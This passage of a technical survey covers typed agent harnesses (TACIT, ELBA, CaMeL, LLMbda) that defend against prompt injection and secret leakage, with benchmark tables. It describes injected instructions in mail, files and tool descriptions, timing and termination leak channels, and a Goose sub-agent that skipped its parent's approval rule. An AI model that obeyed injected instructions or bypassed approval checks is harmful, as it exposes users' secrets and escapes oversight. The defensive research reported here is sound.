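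TACIT's types treat a query to the trusted model as having no effect. This is safe only if the model has no tools and its service keeps nothing from one query to the next. The compiler can't check either condition, or where the model runs. The administrator enters the model's web address in the settings, and if it belongs to a cloud service, the queries carry the secrets to that service.

The user receives results through a separate output channel. When the agent's code prints a `Classified` value, the agent sees asterisks and the user sees the text. If the user asks how long a summary is, the agent can run `summary.map(_.length)` and print the result, but only the user sees the number.

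The agent has to write its callbacks before it knows anything about the secret, so a callback can't adapt to the secret's contents. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026), a later system from the same group, lets a running callback request new code from the trusted model. The compiler checks that code in the same place and under the same rule, so the new code must also be pure.

### The argument that secrets don't leak

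Take two runs of the same snippet that differ only in the contents of the secret files. The claim is that the agent sees the same output in both, leaving aside how long the runs take and whether they finish. This property is called non-interference, and here it depends on six premises:

1. **Every secret arrives in a container.** This rests on the administrator's list of secret paths. The default list in the later version covers common places for keys, such as `.ssh` and `.env`, but not a password in an ordinary source file.
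2. **The agent's code can reach the contents only through methods like `map`.** This rests on TACIT's library, which must not give the agent the capability for `reveal`, and on safe mode, which prevents the agent from forging it.
3. **The compiler notices every capability that a callback captures.** Researchers have machine-checked soundness proofs for the base type system. A proof that safe mode as a whole delivers what it promises is still missing.
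4. **Code can affect the outside world only through capabilities.** This rests on safe mode's limits on library calls and on the judgement of everyone who has written `@assumeSafe`. For exceptions it rests on `Try`.
5. **Functions that accept a container keep its contents from the agent.** For `chat`, this rests on how the administrator has set up the trusted model.
6. **The agent acts only through TACIT.** This rests on the agent's own settings. lampepfl advises users to switch off the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools, since an agent with its ordinary file reader could simply open the secret file.

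Code outside the callbacks behaves the same in both runs, because it can pass containers around but can't print their contents or branch on them. A callback can compute different results in the two runs, but it has no capability to act on the difference, and its result goes back into a container. The same holds for a longer chain of callbacks, since each step starts and ends with a container.

The compiler checks only part of this. It reports no type error if the administrator leaves a path off the list or the user forgets to switch off a built-in tool.

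### Attacks with the types on and off

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user made a malicious request, sometimes asking for secrets openly and sometimes falsely claiming authority. They ran two models through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` containers and once with the secrets as plain text. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

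| Model | Trials | Types on | Types off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | hidden instructions (120) | 100% | 100% |
| | malicious requests (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| | all (131) | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | hidden instructions (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| | malicious requests (11) | 100% | 27.3% |
| | all (131) | 100% | 91.6% |

Without the types, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Claude resisted all the hidden instructions on its own, so the types made a difference for it only when the user was the attacker.

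The 131 trials aren't independent, because they reuse the same tasks and attacks. If they were, finding no leaks would rule out a leak rate above about 2.3% with 95% confidence. The attacks also seem to target the model's judgement more than possible gaps in the compiler. The premises are therefore a better reason to trust TACIT than the trials, which mainly confirm that the implementation works as intended in these cases.

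Both models also completed more of the ordinary tasks with the types on. Claude completed 99.2%, against 83.3% with the types off, and MiniMax completed 90.0%, against 88.3%. Hiding data seems unlikely to make a task easier, and Odersky and colleagues suspect that their set-up explains Claude's result. Claude often ran out of turns or time, and when it noticed an attack, it sometimes stopped to warn the user instead of finishing the task.

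### The cost of writing typed code

An agent has to write Scala that compiles, where it would otherwise just name a tool and its arguments. To measure the cost, Odersky and colleagues used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, with ten runs per task:

| Model | Airline: tool calls | Airline: TACIT | Retail: tool calls | Retail: TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
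| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

TACIT improved every result, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to structured return types and the compiler's error messages. But on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, a difference of five issues.

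Compile errors were rare on τ²-bench. Depending on the model and domain, 0.32% to 7.93% of snippets needed at least one retry, and those snippets needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Compiling took less than a second once the system had warmed up.

The customer-service functions return ordinary records, not `Classified` ones, so the table shows the effect of writing Scala but not the effect of hiding data from the agent.

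LACUNA's results on the same benchmark are less favourable. In that system, a program calls the model to generate code whenever it needs a value of a certain type. With deepseek-v4-flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, while ordinary tool calling solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par", which is hard to accept given a 14-point gap. The compiler rejected 22.4% of this model's code in the retail domain. LACUNA differs from TACIT in more than its types, so the gap doesn't contradict the earlier figures, but it does show that an agent writing typed code can solve fewer tasks than one using ordinary tool calling.

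### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in mail, files and web pages, is a better test of the drawbacks of hiding data. In TACIT's version, the functions that read such material return `Classified` values, so the container keeps hostile text from the model that selects the next action, as well as keeping secrets from the cloud model.

Two models each went through 963 attack trials, and one of the 1,926 attacks succeeded. In that trial, the user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counts any mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues attribute the success to this scoring rule, since the policy allowed the agent to show reviews to the user. That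 seems fair, though the user still read the attacker's recommendation.

It is unclear how strictly this version enforces pure callbacks. The types listed for the functions that send mail or money include no capability, and the agent's instructions explain when side effects inside a callback happen. If callbacks could send mail, this test would provide little evidence about the purity rule.

The share of tasks completed is often lower than for CaMeL, a system that tracks the origin of data while a plan runs:

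| Domain | gemini-2.5-pro: TACIT | gemini-2.5-pro: CaMeL | o4-mini-high: TACIT | o4-mini-high: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.9% | 52.8% | 59.0% | 62.5% |
| Workspace | 50.5% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 81.4% |
| Slack | 40.0% | 48.6% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 64.3% | 1.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |

Odersky and colleagues consider the two systems comparable, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT did worse in all four domains, and by more than 28 points in the workspace domain (mail, calendar and file tasks).

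VirtusLab, a software company that published a walk-through of safe mode, warns that an agent becomes much less useful if its users classify too much. The walk-through shows that outsiders can use the language subset, but VirtusLab didn't try to break its security. All the security results above come from the group that built TACIT.

### Leaks and mistakes that remain

A pure callback can still leak information through its running time. If it takes longer when the secret has a certain property, the agent could learn one bit by timing it. Repeating this could reveal more.

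A callback can also run forever for some secrets and finish for others. Scala's pure function type allows this, but a Koka function with an empty row can't do it because Koka has the label `div` for possible non-termination. Koka's rule would close the termination channel but not the timing channel. TACIT's optional time limit stops the agent from waiting forever, but the agent sees the time-out error and learns that the callback didn't finish.

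External commands are a larger gap. If the agent starts a program such as `git`, that program runs outside Scala and no capture set describes what it does. The protection then depends on which commands the administrator allows. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing a short list of specific, safe commands and sandboxing the whole system.

The types don't prevent wrong actions that the agent has permission to take. The agent can still write a false summary or send the harmless greeting to the wrong person. It can also damage secrets that it can't read. According to Glama, `Classified` "protects confidentiality, not integrity", because an agent can put any text in a container and write it over a secret file. An administrator can forbid such writes, but TACIT allows them by default.

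The later version of TACIT also deliberately lets secrets leave the machine. An agent can log in to a web service with a key that it can't see, or send a classified text to a service and get a classified reply. The administrator can list the permitted hosts. Without that list, a secret can go to any host that the agent's own code names when it asks for network access, so an agent under an attacker's influence could choose where the secret goes. Preventing leaks of classified data therefore depends on the administrator's list, whereas the original design relied on the empty capture set.

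## Agents that write plans and call other agents

A checker can infer a finished plan's row and report it, or it can reject every plan whose row exceeds a declared bound. The report is often enough when a developer writes the plan, because the developer can read `{mail_read, infer, file_write}` next to `save_digest` and decide whether to run it. When a model writes the plan halfway through a run, nobody reads the row. If a hostile message causes the model to write a plan that forwards the mailbox, the checker will correctly infer `mail_send`, but the mail will still go out unless the harness compares the row with a bound.

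There is also a technical reason for fixing the bound first. The checker examines the program that calls the model before that program runs, when the model's plan doesn't exist yet, so somebody has to supply a row for the call. If the bound is `{mail_read, infer, file_write}`, the call and the program around it have all three labels, even if the model then writes a plan that only counts messages. Inside the call, the checker still infers the generated plan's row and tests whether it fits the bound. If it infers a spurious label outside the bound, the model gets a type error and has to rewrite the plan.

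A fixed bound also suits code that keeps changing, because an inferred row would grow to include any effects the new code added. Tan and colleagues let an agent revise its own harness five times, including its prompts and the code that reads documents. Every revision had to satisfy the same types, effect bound and ordering contract, which the revised code could not loosen. Accuracy on 256 financial questions rose from 69.9% to 78.9%.

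### Choosing a bound before there is a plan

Whoever sets the bound has to decide which effects a task needs without seeing a plan for it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging task that may read the repository, edit a test and run code in a sandbox, but may not deploy anything or change credentials. An agent that gets stuck can try another method within those limits. If the bound left out the test edit, the agent would fail at a job the user wanted done. If it included network access that the task might not need, an injected instruction could use that access.

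Types don't help with choosing which capabilities to give an agent. In LACUNA, the variables and tools in scope where the program calls the model determine what the generated code may do. Zhao and colleagues write that the type system "enforces" a small scope "but does not infer it". They gave each agent in their AgentDojo test only the capabilities its task required, and 8 of 1,898 injection attempts still succeeded. An attacker can misuse a capability that the task needs.

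A bound can also be too loose in ways that are hard to notice. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* gives the example of a user who wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The specification requires that neither file exist afterwards, so a plan that deletes `*.txt` satisfies it, and is shorter than a plan with two deletions. The specification needs a frame condition, a statement of what must stay unchanged, such as "all other files are still there". A closed row is a coarse frame condition. The bound `{file_read}` guarantees that the plan changes no file, but a bound that includes `file_write` doesn't specify which files must survive.

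### An agent as a function with an expected type

Language-Based Agent Control is the name that Zhou and colleagues give to writing the whole agent program, including the parts a model generates, in one typed language. ELBA, their Haskell implementation, adds a single function:

`agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t`

`Defs` lists the types and functions that the generated code may use, and `t` is the type that the surrounding program expects at the call. When execution reaches the call, ELBA sends the model the prompt, `Defs` and `t`, and runs the returned program only if it has type `t`.

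The guarantees about `each` depend on its body having no access to the types that its type variables stand for. `agent` needs access to the type that `t` stands for, because it puts that type into the prompt. Haskell allows this through the `Typeable` constraint, which makes a type available at run time. The quantifier therefore guarantees nothing about `agent`, and safety depends on checking each generated program.

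Their main example is an agent that compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer supplies three functions, here in the notation of the mail assistant:

```
dblp_search  : text -> list<doi> ! {bib}
dblp_fetch   : doi -> trusted<entry> ! {bib}
append_entry : trusted<entry> -> () ! {bib}
```

A DOI is a permanent identifier for a paper. The label `bib` stands for `BibIO`, an effect type the developer defines for this library. The expected type of the agent's program is `BibIO ()`, so the program may use these three functions and any pure code, and it returns no value.

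Two restrictions enforce the rule. Haskell's ordinary `writeFile` has the effect type `IO`, so a program that calls it doesn't have the type `BibIO ()`, and the checker rejects it. This stops the agent from writing to the file by another route. The type `trusted<entry>` stops the agent from inventing an entry, because only the library can create values of that type. The effect row alone wouldn't prevent this. If `append_entry` took plain text, an agent could make up a paper and add it using only the `bib` effect.

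The agent can still compute within these limits. For example, it can fetch twenty entries on a topic and sort them by year to find the earliest paper. A conventional design could get the same protection from one tool that fetches an entry and appends it in one step, but the model would have to read the entries one by one to find the earliest.

In a test with 100 topics, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI. A tool-calling agent with web search produced 19 such citations among 1,002 and used about 65 times as many input tokens. Both used Claude Sonnet 5. The tool-calling agent typed out its citations from search results and memory, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the types from the effect of copying entries straight from a database. The combined fetch-and-append tool would presumably have prevented the errors too, though with less freedom to compute.

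### An agent that calls itself

`agent` generates one complete program per call and has no loop. An agent that needs to look at a result before it decides what to do next can write a program that calls `agent` again. Zhou and colleagues give an example along these lines:

```
plan first_look():
  hits = dblp_search("differential privacy")
  if length(hits) > 0:
    entry = dblp_fetch(first(hits))
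    agent("Continue. First search result: " + show(entry))
```

The last line passes what the program has found to a second agent, which can refine the search or start writing entries. The call is inside a program of type `BibIO ()`, so Haskell infers the same type for the call, and nobody has to state the second agent's bound. ELBA sends this type to the model with the prompt. If the DBLP entry contained hostile instructions, the second agent might follow them, but the worst it could do to the file is add genuine entries that don't belong there.

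An agent can also be a callback. Another example summarises a long document in pieces with Haskell's `foldr`, which combines the items of a list into one value. In the assistant's notation, a general version has the type

`fold : ∀ a b e. (list<a>, b, (a, b) -> b ! e) -> b ! e`

The second argument is the starting value, and the callback combines one item with the result so far. In the example, the starting value is an empty string and the callback calls `agent`. The checker works out the agent's expected type in two steps:

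1. The empty string makes `b` a text, so the callback must return text.
2. Haskell's `foldr` takes a pure callback, which corresponds to `e = {}`, so the generated program can't have effects.

If a document is split into fifty pieces, the model generates fifty programs, each of which must be pure. If one piece contains an instruction to mail the document somewhere, the generated program can't send it, even if the model tries to comply. The piece can still cause a misleading summary, which then becomes part of the input to the next call.

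In a plan with the bound `{mail_read, infer}`, the checker could let `e` in the general `fold` stand for the whole bound. All fifty agents would then be allowed to read mail, although none of them needs to. A child agent whose permissions are inferred this way gets all of its parent's permissions unless someone specifies fewer.

### Why a child can be stricter but not looser

Suppose an agent with the bound D₀ writes a program that calls a second agent with the bound D₁. The call has the row D₁, so the program's row contains D₁. The checker accepts the program only if its row fits within D₀, so if the checker accepts the program, D₁ ⊆ D₀. If the second agent's program calls a third agent with the bound D₂, the same check gives D₂ ⊆ D₁, and so on to any depth.

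In ELBA, a parent of type `BibIO ()` can call a child with a pure result type, which can't search or write. The parent can't call a child of type `IO ()`, for the same reason it can't call `writeFile`. Allowing a child only some of the effects in `BibIO` takes more work, because a Haskell effect type is a single name and not a set of labels. To let a child search DBLP without writing, the library's author would have to define a second effect type and a function that converts it to `BibIO`.

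ELBA's library gives finer control over files. A program can open a file only with a `Path` value, which grants access to one folder and everything below it. The program can narrow a path but never widen it. A parent could therefore ask a child for a function of type `Path -> RIO ()`, where `RIO` is the effect type for this kind of file access, and call it with the path of a single subfolder. The library checks the narrowing at run time, and the check covers symbolic links that lead out of the folder.

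Zhou and colleagues prove that every property the host language's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs with agents. They replace each call to `agent` with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the answer and runs it. That function is a well-typed program in the host language, so the same guarantees apply to it. A limit on the depth of nested calls keeps the replacement finite. They treat the model as an arbitrary function, so the theorem holds even if the model is dishonest or incompetent. However, all of the surrounding code, including retries, must be in the typed language. If an agent starts another agent through a shell command, the theorem doesn't cover the second agent.

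### The approval rule that Goose's sub-agent lacked

Tan and colleagues cite a bug in Goose in which a sub-agent ran sensitive tools without the approval that its parent session required. A Goose maintainer acknowledged the report. The approval rule was a setting of the parent session, and nothing forced the sub-agent's setting to be at least as strict.

An inherited effect row would not have fixed this by itself. A session that may write files after approval has the bound `{ask, file_write}`. A child with the same bound can write without asking, and its row still fits. The rule has to be in something the child can't leave out. A developer could give both agents only a tool that asks the user before each write and withhold the plain `write_file`, much as the bibliography library withholds `writeFile` from its agents. In ETAS, an ordering contract can enforce the rule. When one function calls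 another, the runtime adds the second function's monitor to those already active, and every request must satisfy all of them, so a child's own contract can add restrictions but can't remove its parent's.

Both solutions require the sub-agent to run inside the same checked program. If the harness starts it as a separate process with its own settings file, the harness has to copy the rule across and may fail to do so.

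### ELBA under simulated worst-case attacks

Zhou and colleagues evaluated ELBA on the Slack tasks of AgentDojo, which combine 21 user tasks with 5 injected instructions to make 105 trials. With ordinary attacks, all four models resisted every injection even without ELBA's policies, so the benchmark couldn't show whether the policies helped. They therefore made the attacks succeed by construction. Whenever a sub-agent received data with an injected instruction in it, ELBA replaced the sub-agent's entire prompt with that data. The sub-agent then had no task except the attacker's. Seven rounds of the 105 trials gave these results:

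| Model | Injections resisted: policies on | Policies off | Tasks completed: policies on | Policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

With policies on, the benchmark scored 29 of the 2,940 trials as successful attacks because the agent had opened a certain web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found no security violation, since the request carried no data. That seems reasonable, but it means the perfect score depends on a judgement by the system's designers.

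The policies reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%, depending on the model. Even without any attack, the models completed 8 to 10 of the 21 user tasks with policies on and 14 to 18 with them off, so the attacks aren't the main reason for the reduction.

Zhou and colleagues wrote these policies using LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control, rather than effect rows. LIO puts labels on data to record where it came from and who may see it. The expected type `DC ()` ensures before a run that the program acts only through LIO's functions. During the run, LIO checks whether each action may go ahead by comparing its destination with the computation's current label, which changes with everything the computation reads. In one of the paper's examples, a program fetches a page from an untrusted site and then tries to show it to the user. The program has the right type,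 but LIO stops it from showing the page because the untrusted page has influenced everything after the fetch.

A user might well have wanted to see that page. The lost tasks therefore indicate how much useful work a conservative bound can block, here the rule that an agent drops to the trust level of whatever it has read. The evaluation doesn't measure how many harmless plans a bound on effect labels would reject.

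By delegating reading to a sub-agent, a developer can avoid some of the restrictions that the reading would place on the parent agent. LIO can run the sub-agent in isolation, so that its reading doesn't change the parent's label. LIO returns the result in a sealed container, which the parent can pass unopened to a tool for sending messages. The sub-agent keeps its tools, but LIO checks each use against what the sub-agent has read.

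Type errors were a minor expense. Runs needed 0.13 retries on average, and 7 of 2,688 exceeded the limit on retries.

### Plans written before or after reading data

An attacker has less to influence when the plan is complete before the agent reads any outside data. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes how CaMeL does this. A model turns the user's request into a program before it contacts the outside world, and an interpreter then runs the program. Text from mail or web pages only fills variables, so it can't add an action. A checker could infer the program's effect row once, and that row would cover the whole task. So far, the approach has worked with small sets of tools whose effects are known in advance, but a web browser doesn't provide such a set.

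Meijer's proposal also has the model write the whole workflow first, then adds a verification step before the run. For example, a rule might forbid text from `fetch_email` in the body of a `send_email` call to an address outside the company. Suppose a tool's description contains an instruction to add a step that mails everything to a stranger. The malicious step is then in the plan from the start, so writing the plan first, as CaMeL does, would not stop the attack alone, but the verifier catches it. Meijer gives no measurements of how such workflows affect an agent's success.

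*Soteria* (2026) applies a program verifier to complete plans and treats nested plans much as a type checker treats functions. When one plan calls another, the verifier uses only the inner plan's contract, not its code. The contract states what must hold before and after the plan runs.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so they have no complete plan to verify. Inferring a row for each new piece of code doesn't limit the next piece, whereas an inherited bound limits every piece the agent writes. ELBA, which is designed for such agents, completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with both systems' policies on, but took about three times as long because it queries the model again after reading data. The two systems enforce different policies, so the difference in completed tasks isn't due only to when the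 model writes its code.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a small language with operations to query a model, copy a conversation temporarily, clear it, and run code that the model returns. The programmer can choose to keep the planning conversation away from untrusted data, as CaMeL does, or to let the model write new code after reading that data. The language has no static types and instead labels every value at run time. A proof in Lean shows that secrets can't influence public results, though an observer may still learn something about the secrets when a program fails to finish.

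Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL. CaMeL raises the label of a variable only in the branch that runs, so a program can reveal a secret through an assignment it skips. A checker that examines both branches before the program runs, as the row rule for conditionals requires, does not miss the skipped assignment. The other leak is in the Python loop around CaMeL's interpreter, which retries after a policy blocks a program. Whether the policy blocks it can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and the loop allows many attempts. ELBA retries only after a type error, before the rejected program has called any tool.

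On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.
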